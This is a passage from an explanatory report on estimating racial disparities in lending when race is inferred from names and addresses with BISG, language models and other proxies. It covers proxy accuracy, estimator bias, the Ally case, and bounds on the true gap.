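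Adding first names to surnames and addresses requires assuming that, within each race, first names are independent of both surname and place. This is doubtful because fashions in names vary by region and social class. Coverage of first names was also poor at first. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most common source had just 4,250 first names and omitted five of the seven distinctively Black names checked, including at least some of those most useful for inferring race.

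Newer software fills many of these gaps with names from the voter files of six Southern states, where people state their race when they register. Another version, fully Bayesian BISG, also allows for errors in the census surname counts. According to *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), this version improves accuracy most for racial minorities.

### Two meanings of accuracy

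Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They used ZIP codes for location and labelled each voter with the most probable race. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but labelling everyone White would have been right for 67%.

A single accuracy figure does not separate precision (the share of people labelled Black who are Black) from recall (the share of Black people who are labelled Black).

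| Group | Precision: share of those given the label who belong to the group | Recall: share of the group given the right label | Share of the group labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 74% | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 79% | 13% |
| Asian | 67% | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 20% | 13% | 41% |

The column that Xin and colleagues call "accuracy" is precision, so its figure of 74% for Black voters means that 74% of the voters BIFSG labelled Black were Black. BIFSG found only 65% of Black voters and labelled almost a third of them White, but a reader could easily take the 74% to mean that it found three quarters of them. It labelled about 140,000 Black voters White and only 82,000 White voters Black, although Xin and colleagues describe the errors between the two groups as comparatively balanced.

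Precision also depends on the share of people in the data who are Black. BIFSG labelled 6.6% of North Carolina's White voters Black. With the same error rates, 71% of the people labelled Black in the loan example would be Black. If only 5% of the lender's applicants were Black, precision would fall to 34%, because there would be more White applicants to mislabel and fewer Black applicants to identify. The error rates would probably also change in a different population, so published figures may not apply to a particular lender.

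### Mortgage applicants and small businesses

The CFPB's 2014 validation compared BISG estimates with the race that mortgage applicants had reported. The correlation between the estimated probability of being Black and reported Black identity was 0.70. The corresponding figures were 0.77 for White, 0.81 for Hispanic and 0.83 for Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. In 95% of random pairs of one Black and one non-Black applicant, BISG assigned the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black.

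This is a good result for ranking people, but it says little about how well a cut-off would label them. The report's counts show the difference:

| Cut-off for the label "Black" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 60% |
| 80% | 89% | 39% |

With the stricter cut-off, BISG classifies only 4,630 of the 11,871 Black applicants as Black. Partly for this reason, the bureau used the probabilities directly in its own analyses instead of a cut-off.

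Even without a strict cut-off, labels can distort a headcount. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that giving each Florida voter the most probable label overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities instead understated it by 1.4 points. How such errors affect the approval gaps in an audit is a separate question.

BISG performed worse among small-business borrowers. Greenwald and colleagues studied loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal COVID-19 relief scheme, and reported a correlation of 0.52 between BISG and self-reported Black identity. When they drew each borrower's label at random according to the BISG probabilities, the correlation was 0.37, or 0.41 with first names added. Fewer than half of the Black borrowers were labelled correctly, and only 36% of those labelled Black were Black.

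The small-business study's result differs from the mortgage study's partly because it used random labels, which produce more errors than choosing the most probable group. It also relied on ZIP codes, which are larger and more mixed than block groups, and on borrowers with LinkedIn profiles, who may be better educated than most. Neither correlation is a fixed property of BISG.

### Whom the method misreads

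Surnames are much less useful for identifying Black Americans than Hispanic or Asian Americans. Black and White Americans share many surnames, largely because of slavery. Greenwald and colleagues list the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, including Williams, Johnson and Smith. Jackson is the only one of the ten whose bearers are mostly Black (53%). In the CFPB's data, surname alone had a correlation of 0.40 with Black identity, compared with 0.81 for Asian or Pacific Islander identity.

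BISG therefore relies heavily on the address to tell Black applicants from White ones, and makes more errors in integrated neighbourhoods. It would almost certainly label a Black applicant named Smith in the 95% White area above as White. Among borrowers whom BISG or a photograph identified as Black, those in ZIP codes with an above-median Black population were 27 percentage points less likely to have been identified by the photograph alone.

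The errors aren't random, because income also varies by neighbourhood. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that BISG more often labels Black and Hispanic voters White if they live in richer and better-educated areas. Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG was also more likely to miss Black borrowers who had a postgraduate degree themselves. Lenders care about income and education, so these errors can bias an estimated approval gap as well as make it less precise.

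Changing surnames at marriage can also cause errors. If a Hispanic woman in California takes the surname Smith from her husband, BISG gives her a 5% probability of being Hispanic. Women change their names at marriage far more often than men, so the errors may differ by sex, which is a problem when auditing outcomes for groups such as Hispanic women.

BISG rarely identifies multiracial or Native people correctly. It gave 682 of the 741 multiracial applicants in the CFPB's mortgage data a probability below 10% of being multiracial. It gave five applicants a probability above 90% of being American Indian or Alaska Native, but none of them reported that identity. Common software combines both groups into "Other", so an auditor can't study them separately.

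Other groups have no category of their own. The federal categories behind the CFPB's tables classify people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, and they don't separate Vietnamese from Indian Americans. A lender could reject any of these groups unusually often without BISG revealing it.

Census undercounts probably matter less, unless they are concentrated in particular places. If the census missed 5% of Black people everywhere, the surname-based probability that someone named Smith is Black would fall only from 22.2% to about 21.3%. The area term wouldn't change, because the undercount would reduce a group's local and national totals by the same proportion. An undercount limited to a few city neighbourhoods would cause larger errors, because it would make their residents look less likely to be Black.

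### Asking people, or finding their answers elsewhere

The main alternatives measure different things and raise different objections.

| Source | What it measures | Privacy or consent objection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking all applicants | Race as they report it | The lender holds race alongside its decisions |
| Surveying a sample | Race as respondents report it | Fewer people disclose it, but someone still has to store the answers |
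| Linking to other records | Usually race as people reported it elsewhere | They gave the information for another purpose |
| Photographs | Race as a viewer or a classifier perceives it | People did not post their pictures for this use |
| Names and addresses | Probable race, based on other people's answers | Applicants may not know about the guess or be able to correct it |

The federal government prefers that people report their own race, but a voluntary question may get few answers. Greenwald and colleagues found race data for only 933,645 of 4,775,702 Paycheck Protection loans, or about 20%.

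A survey needs fewer answers, so more effort can go into getting each one. Suppose an outside firm writes to 2,000 randomly chosen applicants from the loan example and 600 reply, of whom 120 are Black. The standard error of the approval gap would be about 5 percentage points, so the survey would probably detect the 15-point gap. Uneven response rates could still bias the estimate. The firm could report only totals to the lender, but an American lender would probably still have to fit the survey within the narrow allowance for self-testing.

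Linking customers' records to data that already include race avoids asking them for it again. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) cites researchers who have linked bank accounts to voter files and credit scores to mortgage data. However, voter files cover only registered voters and mortgage data cover only mortgage applicants, so the linked sample may not represent a lender's other customers.

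Linking records is often technically straightforward. Dasanaike tried several methods of finding North Carolina voters who had moved, using only names and birth years, and each found nearly all of them. The link is harder to justify legally and ethically. Confidentiality rules may forbid it, and people who stated their race in order to vote did not agree to let a lender use it.

### Perceived and self-reported race

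Greenwald and colleagues matched business owners to their LinkedIn photographs, classified the faces with software and then reviewed the results by hand. Their classifications had a correlation of 0.87 with self-reported Black identity, far above the figure for BISG. But they could classify only about 11,000 of the 161,000 firms in their lending marketplace data, partly because they required strict evidence that each profile belonged to the right person. The software also made more errors in very bright or dim lighting and often misclassified South Asian people as Black.

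A photograph shows how others might perceive an applicant's race, which can differ from the race the applicant reports on a form. If a loan officer meets applicants and treats them differently because of their appearance, perceived race may be the better measure. But perceptions vary between observers. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite evidence that mortgage lenders are more likely to record a race that differs from the applicant's own answer when the lender and applicant belong to different racial groups.

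Self-reported race seems the better target for the credit model in the loan example, which doesn't use photographs. It provides one consistent answer per form and matches the records that mortgage lenders already collect. An auditor who suspects that employees react to names might instead want to know what race a typical reader would infer from a name, a third concept that neither a form nor a photograph measures directly.

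### Machine learning and language models

No single method of inferring race from names and addresses is best for every purpose. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez compared several on 267,212 Paycheck Protection loans to people who had reported their race. BIFSG was best at labelling Black and White owners, while surnames alone were best for Hispanic and Asian owners. Zest Race Predictor, a machine-learning model trained on voter files, came closest to the overall racial mix. NamePrism, a classifier built to recognise nationalities, estimated that 83% of owners were White and 3% Black, when the self-reported figures were 56% and 24%.

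Every method overcounted White owners and undercounted Black ones, the reverse of the CFPB's result for mortgages. One likely reason is that Black people made up a larger share of the loan data than of the national population, but a smaller share of the mortgage data. Census-based guesses tend to pull both shares towards the national average. Assigning each owner a single label probably added to the undercount in the loan data.

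Language models can now do better than BISG on some tests. Dasanaike gave models a voter's full name and county and asked for a racial category. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83.8% of a Florida sample correctly, compared with 78.0% for BISG with first and middle names. It correctly identified 82% of Black voters, compared with 67% for BISG, but slightly fewer White voters than BISG did. The sample contained equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so the overall accuracy would differ for a typical lender's applicants.

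Memorised voter files don't seem to explain the result. The advantage also appeared in Alabama and South Carolina, whose files are never posted publicly, and Gemini remained accurate for people who registered after its training data ended. It also reduced the link between neighbourhood income and errors for Black voters in three states, though not for Hispanic voters.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model and settings. Of 35 models that Dasanaike tested at their lowest reasoning settings, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat BISG with first and middle names in all four states. GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly with reasoning switched off. Its accuracy fell to 33% with high reasoning, a setting at which it labelled 91% of the balanced sample White. An auditor should therefore test the exact model and settings on people of known race before relying on the labels.

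Most of these models also return one label instead of well-calibrated probabilities. Calibration means that among people given a 70% probability of being Black, about 70% are Black. In Florida, GPT-4o's probabilities were less well calibrated than BISG's, but a small classifier that Dasanaike trained on labels from a language model did better than both.

Chasalow and colleagues use language models in a more limited way, to write lists of surnames typical of each group. Their method, ℓBISG, combines these lists with data on where groups live to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group. It can cover groups that have no census surname table, and they tested it on Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 census and on religious groups in Lebanon. The lists can't serve as labels by themselves. "Lee" appears on the Asian list, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or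 Black.

Sending applicants' names and locations to an outside company's language model may breach a lender's privacy commitments. A lender can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. In every state, two such models from DeepSeek came within one percentage point of the version of BISG that includes first and middle names when Dasanaike enabled their reasoning. Even then, applicants haven't agreed to have their race inferred. European law probably gives an inferred ethnicity the same protection as one that a person has stated.

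## How wrong group labels distort the measured gap

An auditor who has BISG probabilities but no record of anyone's race must use them to estimate each group's approval rate. The thresholded estimator assigns each applicant to their most probable group and treats that label as correct. Some auditors label every applicant this way, while others require the probability to exceed a cut-off such as 80% and drop everyone below it.

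The weighted estimator avoids labels by counting each applicant in every group, in proportion to the probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability that applicant i is Black, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the application and 0 if it did not, the estimated Black approval rate is

Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

An approved applicant with a 30% probability of being Black adds 0.3 to the counts of both Black approvals and Black applicants. The White approval rate uses the probabilities of being White in the same way.

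Either estimator can overstate or understate a gap. The direction depends on which applicants the proxy gets wrong and how the lender treated them.

### Two sets of errors with the same true gap

Suppose that in the loan example the proxy labels 500 of the 2,000 Black applicants as White, and 500 of the 8,000 White applicants as Black. It gets 90% of the labels right, and both labelled groups are the correct size.

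In case 1, the lender approved the mislabelled applicants at the usual rate for their true race. In case 2, it approved 40% of the White applicants labelled Black and 55% of the Black applicants labelled White. BISG could easily produce case 2, because the Black applicants it labels White tend to live in richer areas, and the White applicants it labels Black may live in poorer ones. In both cases the lender approved 900 Black and 4,800 White applicants in total, so the true ratio is 0.75.

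| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of 1,500 Black applicants labelled Black | 675 (45%) | 625 (41.7%) |
| Approved, of 500 White applicants labelled Black | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) |
| **Approved, of all 2,000 labelled Black** | 975 (48.8%) | 825 (41.3%) |
| Approved, of 7,500 White applicants labelled White | 4,500 (60%) | 4,600 (61.3%) |
| Approved, of 500 Black applicants labelled White | 225 (45%) | 275 (55%) |
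| **Approved, of all 8,000 labelled White** | 4,725 (59.1%) | 4,875 (60.9%) |
| Thresholded ratio | 0.83 | 0.68 |

In case 1 the lender passes the four-fifths rule when it should fail. In case 2 it fails by much more than it should. The usual 95% interval doesn't reveal either problem, because it accounts only for chance error. It runs from 0.79 to 0.87 in case 1 and from 0.64 to 0.72 in case 2, and neither range contains the true ratio.

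For the weighted estimator, suppose the proxy gives everyone it labels Black a 75% probability of being Black, and everyone it labels White a 6.25% probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since 1,500 of the 2,000 people labelled Black are Black, as are 500 of the 8,000 labelled White. In case 1 the estimated rates are

Black: (0.75 × 975 + 0.0625 × 4,725) / (0.75 × 2,000 + 0.0625 × 8,000) = 1,026.6 / 2,000 = 51.3%

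White: (0.25 × 975 + 0.9375 × 4,725) / (0.25 × 2,000 + 0.9375 × 8,000) = 4,673.4 / 8,000 = 58.4%,

which gives a ratio of 0.88. The same calculation for case 2 gives 46.2% and 59.7%, a ratio of 0.77. Weighting therefore does worse than thresholding in case 1 and better in case 2. An auditor who sees only the labels, the probabilities and the decisions can't tell which case applies.

### How mixing shrinks a gap

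Case 1 follows a simple rule. Let r<sub>k</sub> be the true approval rate of race k, and n<sub>k→j</sub> the number of people of race k whom the proxy labels j. If mislabelled people have their own race's usual approval rate, the rate measured for label j is

m<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> n<sub>k→j</sub> r<sub>k</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> n<sub>k→j</sub>.

This is the mixing formula. Each labelled group's rate is an average of the true rates, weighted by the group's actual composition. With two groups, let c<sub>B</sub> and c<sub>W</sub> be the precision of the two labels, meaning the share of people with each label who belong to that group. Then

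m<sub>B</sub> = c<sub>B</sub>r<sub>B</sub> + (1 − c<sub>B</sub>)r<sub>W</sub> and m<sub>W</sub> = c<sub>W</sub>r<sub>W</sub> + (1 − c<sub>W</sub>)r<sub>B</sub>.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

m<sub>W</sub> − m<sub>B</sub> = (c<sub>B</sub> + c<sub>W</sub> − 1)(r<sub>W</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>).

In the loan example, the multiplier is 0.75 + 0.9375 − 1, or 0.6875, so the measured gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.3. If the labels were pure guesswork, c<sub>B</sub> and c<sub>W</sub> would equal the groups' shares of all applicants, so the multiplier and the measured gap would both be zero.

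The weighted estimator mixes the groups a second time, because it averages the rates of the two labelled groups. Here the second mixing shrinks the gap by the same factor as the first, from 10.3 points to 7.1, so weighting does worse in case 1 even though its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

### When the errors are related to the outcome

The mixing formula fails in case 2 because the mislabelled applicants aren't typical of their race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out what happens then. Their formula for the thresholded estimator's error in one group's approval rate simplifies to

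measured rate − true rate = (1 − precision) × D₁ − (1 − recall) × D₂.

D₁ is the approval rate of outsiders whom the proxy wrongly puts in the group minus the approval rate of members it labels correctly. D₂ is the approval rate of members the proxy misses minus the approval rate of members it labels correctly. Recall, as before, is the share of the group's members that the proxy labels correctly.

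Precision and recall for the Black label are both 75% in the loan example. In case 1, D₁ is 15 points and D₂ is zero, so the measured Black approval rate is 0.25 × 15, or 3.75 points, too high. In case 2, D₁ is −1.7 points and D₂ is 13.3 points, so the measured rate is 3.75 points too low, almost entirely because the proxy misses Black applicants who are unusually likely to get loans.

With a proxy based on location, D₁ mostly reflects how the lender treats people of different races in the same kind of neighbourhood, while D₂ mostly reflects differences between neighbourhoods among people of the same race. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall, which gives D₂ more influence. The people still labelled "Black" then live in the most segregated areas, where approval rates tend to be lower.

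An extreme example from Chen and colleagues has two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. An advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap is 40 points. Thresholding assigns everyone in each neighbourhood to its majority group and gives an estimated gap of 100 points, while weighting gives the correct 40 points.

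Weighting works in this example because the lender treats neighbours alike, whatever their race. In general, if the probabilities are correct, the error in the weighted Black approval rate is

−(average covariance between being Black and getting approval, among people with the same proxy information) / (share of applicants who are Black).

If White applicants get more approvals than Black applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, the covariance is negative, so weighting overstates the Black approval rate and understates the gap. If Black applicants do better than these White applicants, weighting overstates the gap. In a variation by Chen and colleagues, the lender approves the disadvantaged group at a rate 10 points higher than its neighbours. The true gap is 10 points, but thresholding gives 46 and weighting gives 18.

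The researchers also tested both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race. The public data omit surnames, so the proxy was the racial mix of the applicant's census tract. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants, and stricter cut-offs overstated them more. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Weighting understated both gaps because most people lived in tracts where White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could err in either direction and weighting was nearly correct.

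Chen and colleagues warn against taking these results as support for a low cut-off. The error was smaller at 50% because two opposing errors partly cancelled, which may not happen with another lender's data. The weighted estimator has only one source of error, so the direction of that error is easier to predict. However, the prediction requires accurate probabilities, and BISG overcounted Black mortgage applicants in the CFPB's test.

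### Using the probabilities in a regression

Regulators have also used the probabilities in another way that is easily confused with weighting. The CFPB has not published all the details of its procedure. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), Zhang, an economist at a federal bank regulator, assumed in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (2018) that the bureau put the probabilities directly into a linear regression.

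Such a regression fits a straight line relating the outcome to the probability of being Black. The estimated gap is the difference between the line's values at probabilities 0 and 1. In case 1 of the loan example, the approval rate falls by 10.3 points as the probability rises by 0.6875, from 0.0625 to 0.75. Extending the line to the full range from 0 to 1 gives 10.3 / 0.6875, or 15 points, which is correct. In case 2 the same calculation turns 19.7 points into 28.6.

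| Estimated gap, in percentage points | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Thresholded | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Weighted | 7.1 | 13.5 |
| Regression on probabilities | 15.0 | 28.6 |

The regression reverses the effect of mixing, but it also magnifies any link between the proxy's errors and the outcome. This helps explain why studies that all use "BISG probabilities" can disagree about the direction of the error.

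### Evidence that proxies overstate gaps

The best-known evidence of overstatement comes from *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), a study that the lenders' trade association AFSA commissioned from the consultancy Charles River Associates. Baines and Courchane used a proprietary set of mortgages with self-reported race to compare annual percentage rates across groups without any controls. They first used reported race, then BISG probabilities, following what they describe as the CFPB's method.

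With reported race, Black borrowers paid 14.1 basis points more than White borrowers (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). With BISG, the gap was 26.4 basis points, or 87% larger. For Hispanic borrowers, the gap rose from 19.0 to 29.7. Asian borrowers paid 5.2 basis points less than White borrowers, and BISG exaggerated that difference to 7.3.

The pattern of errors resembles case 2. In census tracts where fewer than 10% of residents were Black, BISG with an 80% cut-off missed 98% of Black applicants. It also missed more Black and Hispanic applicants at higher incomes and credit scores. The people BISG labels as Black at this cut-off are therefore poorer than Black borrowers in general, and probably pay higher rates.

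AFSA had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is straightforward, and Zhang reached a similar conclusion while working for a regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Using mortgage data, Zhang found that BISG predicted reported race better than surname or location alone. Maximum classification, which assigns each borrower the most probable race, gave more accurate estimates of pricing gaps than the methods then in use. According to Xin and colleagues, the BISG-based analyses in both studies tended to overestimate gaps.

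### Evidence that proxies understate them, or do both

The small-business study by Greenwald and colleagues found the opposite. It covered applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards each application to several lenders. When the researchers classified applicants' race from photographs, lenders approved 6.2% of applications from Black applicants and 8.5% of the others, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. With BISG, the rates were 7.0% and 8.3%, a gap of 1.3 points. The impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.84, so the lenders as a whole fail the four-fifths rule when race is classified from photographs but pass it with BISG.

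The approval rates for each type of error show how this happened.

| Race by photograph | Race by BISG | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 5.6% |
| Black | Not Black | 6.7% |
| Not Black | Black | 8.7% |
| Not Black | Not Black | 8.5% |

BISG missed Black applicants who were approved more often than average, which by itself would lower the measured Black approval rate by about 0.6 points. But it also counted some non-Black applicants as Black, and their much higher approval rate raised the measured rate by about 1.4 points. The second effect was larger, as in case 1.

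This study drew labels at random from the BISG probabilities, which on average gives the same approval rates as weighting by them. Its result therefore agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the weighted estimator understates the gap. The gap was still smaller with BISG (1.1 points instead of 1.8) after the researchers controlled for the lender, the year and the amount requested. However, the photographs cover only a small share of applicants.

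In the North Carolina data that Xin and colleagues used, the errors go in different directions for different groups. The researchers assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, then compared the extra monthly premium, relative to White voters, under three methods.

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Proxy labels |
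|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

For the middle column, the researchers isolated the effect of mixing by giving every voter the average premium for their true race and then grouping voters by their proxy labels. People labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than the true White average and people labelled White would pay $0.37 more, a gap of $1.71. Mixing shrinks the gap for every minority group because White people are the largest group and have the lowest average premium.

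With actual premiums, the Black–White gap grows to $3.42, twice the mixing-only figure. Both premiums and the proxy's errors vary by ZIP code. White voters labelled Black tend to live in areas with many Black residents, where premiums are higher, so they raise the average premium for people labelled Black. For Hispanic and Asian voters, this effect is too weak to outweigh the shrinkage.

Proxy labels still distorted the gaps after Xin and colleagues added controls. With adjustment for age and sex, the Black–White gap was $2.55 using self-reported race and $3.26 using proxy labels. Adding local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the figures to $1.74 and $2.27, so the proxy still overstated the gap by about 30%. The proxy had understated the Hispanic gap before the researchers added controls, but slightly overstated it afterward.

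The premiums in this study depend only on age, sex and ZIP code, so the link between location and outcome is unusually strong. It would probably be weaker for a lender that looks at each applicant's own finances. The study is evidence that the direction of the error can change, even between groups in one data set, but it is not a reliable guide to the error's size.

### The Ally case

The dispute over these errors began with car loans. When an American finances a car through a dealer, the lender usually sets a minimum interest rate based on the buyer's credit, and the dealer may add a markup and keep some of the extra interest. Lenders commonly capped the markup at 2.5 percentage points for loans of up to five years and 2 points for longer ones. Neither the dealer nor the lender recorded the buyer's race.

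In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally, a large car lender, to pay $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers. They alleged that Ally's policy of letting dealers choose the markup, and rewarding them for higher ones, had led to higher charges for minority borrowers. The evidence came from comparing average markups across groups identified with BISG. According to estimates in the order, about 100,000 Black, 125,000 Hispanic and 10,000 Asian borrowers had paid more than similar White borrowers. Cases against Honda's finance company, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota's finance company followed by early 2016.

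The bureau argued that it had no realistic alternative to a proxy, and it considered BISG the most accurate one available. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2014) explained that a gap in discretionary markups would typically count as discrimination unless the lender could meet Regulation B's "legitimate business need" test. Ally had proposed controls for other influences on the markup but, according to the order, had not provided adequate evidence that they reflected legitimate business needs.

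Critics attacked both the proxy and the comparison. A report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) called the bureau's method "junk science" in its title. Baines and Courchane argued that the errors compound when the bureau calculates harm, because it multiplies the estimated gap by the estimated number of minority borrowers. In their mortgage data, BISG overstated the Black–White rate gap by 87% and the number of Black applicants by 41%. If both errors were as large for car loans, the estimated harm to Black borrowers would be about 2.6 times too large.

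They also pointed out that probabilities don't identify the victims, and wanted borrowers to confirm their race before receiving any compensation. In their data on 8.2 million car loans, the BISG probabilities added up to about 1 million Black borrowers. Almost 93,000 of these came from nearly 6 million borrowers who each had less than a 10% chance of being Black.

Critics' other objection was that the bureau had compared borrowers who were not alike. Dealers charge different markups, so a lender's overall figures could show a gap even if every dealer charged all its customers the same markup. According to *The Regulatory Landscape for Indirect Auto Lenders After Ally*, critics wanted to compare people with similar credit who borrowed similar amounts from the same dealer at about the same time. Baines and Courchane noted that the Justice Department had accepted several business reasons for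 varying markups, such as a competing offer, when it settled with two dealers in 2007. After adding controls and adjusting for errors in the proxy, they could largely explain the remaining differences in markups.

The critics were right that a raw gap based on BISG couldn't establish how much Ally's borrowers had lost. But their own estimate of the error can't establish this either, because it comes from mortgage rates. Mortgage rates depend heavily on credit history, while markups depend more on the dealer and on bargaining, so the two may relate to neighbourhood differently. Baines and Courchane recommended a stricter cut-off for older loans, which reduces the number of people counted as Black but doesn't necessarily correct the gap. Chen and colleagues found that a stricter cut-off made the measured gap in mortgage approvals too wide.

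Comparing customers of the same dealer also addresses a narrower question than the bureau's. If dealers with many Black customers set higher markups for everyone, the lender's policy still allows the gap that results, and controlling for the dealer would hide it. Whether that gap should count depends on whether the dealers had a good reason for the higher markups.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. In a study for the Chicago Fed, the economist Lanning applied BISG to the CFPB's own car loan data, again found disparities, and identified racial animus among dealers as the likely source of higher rates for Black borrowers. AFSA replied in *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) that BISG can be flawed and that the findings conflict with research it had commissioned. Congress voided the CFPB's guidance on car lending in 2018, and under the 2026 changes to Regulation B the CFPB would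 no longer bring such a case on disparate impact grounds.

### How a lender can improve the measured gap

If a regulator uses a proxy for race to judge a lender, the lender benefits from approving people whom the proxy labels Black, whether or not they are Black. Suppose the lender in case 1 approves 200 more of the 500 White applicants labelled Black and changes nothing else. The approval rate for the Black label rises from 48.8% to 58.8%, and the thresholded ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.99. The lender approves no additional Black applicants, but the true White approval rate rises to 62.5%, so the true ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.72.

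Even without intending to cheat, a developer who tries many models and keeps the one with the best BISG-based ratio will tend to choose a model that approves more people in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Some of those people are White, and Black applicants who live elsewhere gain little.

Greenwald and colleagues mathematically modeled lenders' incentives under such a rule. In the model, loans to Black applicants are worth less to the lender on average, and the lender can observe race or something related to it, such as education. The regulator sees only BISG probabilities and limits the measured gap. The lender profits most by making approval easier for applicants with a higher BISG probability of being Black. But among applicants with the same probability, the difference between Black and non-Black approval rates is the same as it would be without regulation.

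The researchers set the model's parameters to match the Lendio data. Without regulation, lenders would approve 9.0% of non-Black and 4.6% of Black applicants. If the regulator required a measured gap of zero, the measured approval rate would be 8.1% for both groups, while the true rates would be 8.2% for non-Black and 7.2% for Black applicants. The rule would help Black applicants considerably because many of them have high BISG probabilities, but about a quarter of the original gap would remain, undetected by the regulator.

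It is harder to show that real lenders behave this way. Non-Black applicants labelled Black were approved more often (8.7%) than Black applicants labelled non-Black (6.7%), which is consistent with the model. But BISG also understates the gap in the model's unregulated version (3.6 points instead of 4.4), so measurement error alone could explain the pattern. Greenwald and colleagues also found that, compared with photographs, BISG tended to make banks look better and online lenders look worse. Banks may be responding to closer supervision, or online lenders may attract more of the highly educated Black borrowers whom BISG misses.

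Using applicants' actual race to audit lenders would remove the incentive to favour people whose surname and address suggest they are Black. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that the change would increase lending to Black borrowers but also shift loans towards richer and better-educated areas. Poorer people in mostly Black neighbourhoods, including some White residents, could lose loans they now get partly because of where they live.

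## Correcting or bounding a disparity when race is inferred

An auditor with BISG probabilities can calculate a thresholded, a weighted and a regression estimate from the same loan records and get three different gaps. More records won't show which is right. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would allow only one value for it. The impact ratio is identified when the auditor knows every applicant's race. It usually isn't identified when the auditor has only a proxy for race, because lenders that treat Black applicants very differently can produce identical records.

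### How far the true ratio can range

In case 1, the proxy mislabels 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and the lender approves them at the usual rate for their true race. The auditor has this information:

| | Black members | White members | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 1,500 | 500 | 975 |
| Labelled White | 500 | 7,500 | 4,725 |

If the probabilities are well calibrated, the auditor knows how many members of each labelled group are Black but not which ones, so the auditor can't count how many of the Black members got loans.

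If the lender approved all 500 White applicants labelled Black and rejected all 500 Black applicants labelled White, only 475 Black applicants got loans (24%), compared with 5,225 White applicants (65%). The impact ratio is then 0.36. At the other extreme, all 975 approvals among applicants labelled Black went to Black applicants, as did 500 of the approvals among those labelled White. The Black approval rate is then 74%, the White rate is 53% and the ratio is 1.40. Without further assumptions, the true ratio could lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1.40. A hundred times as many applications with the same approval rates would give the same range.

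Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, derived these bounds for the general case. Among people with the same proxy information, let q be the share who are Black and a the share whom the lender approved. The share who are both Black and approved must then lie between

max(0, q + a − 1) and min(q, a).

In the group labelled Black, q is 75% and a is 48.75%, so the overlap is between 23.75% and 48.75%. Summing the lower limits across all proxy values gives the lowest possible number of Black approvals, and summing the upper limits gives the highest. In a two-group comparison, no method can narrow these bounds without more data or another assumption, because each value inside them could result from some possible pattern of decisions.

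The bounds shrink to a single value only if the proxy perfectly predicts race or perfectly predicts the decision. For the lender that approved everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one, address perfectly predicts the decision. The bounds therefore give the correct gap of 40 points, even though address predicts race poorly.

Real proxies rarely come close to either condition. Suppose the proxy in case 1 labelled 98% of applicants correctly, and 1,900 of the 2,000 applicants it labelled Black were Black. The ratio could still be anything from 0.67 to 0.87. Kallus and colleagues got quite wide bounds when they used location and income as proxies in mortgage data. They got narrow bounds in a study of warfarin (a blood thinner) dosing, where they could use genetic data to predict race.

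An auditor can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions that readers can judge. If approval rates for Black and White applicants with the same label differ by at most 20 points, the range in case 1 becomes 0.71 to 1.06. If Black applicants are also approved no more often than White applicants with the same label, the range becomes 0.71 to 0.88. A reader who finds 20 points too strict can repeat the calculation with 30.

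### Two assumptions that give a single answer

To get one figure instead of a range, the auditor must assume that some relationship is absent. The weighted estimator is correct if approval is unrelated to race among people with the same proxy information. A Black and a White applicant with the same surname and neighbourhood would then have the same chance of a loan. In case 1, the weighted estimator gives a ratio of 0.88.

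Alternatively, the auditor can assume that approval is unrelated to the proxy among people of the same race. A Black applicant whom the proxy labels White would then have the same chance of a loan as one it labels Black. If b and w are the true Black and White approval rates, the two labelled groups give two equations:

0.75b + 0.25w = 0.4875
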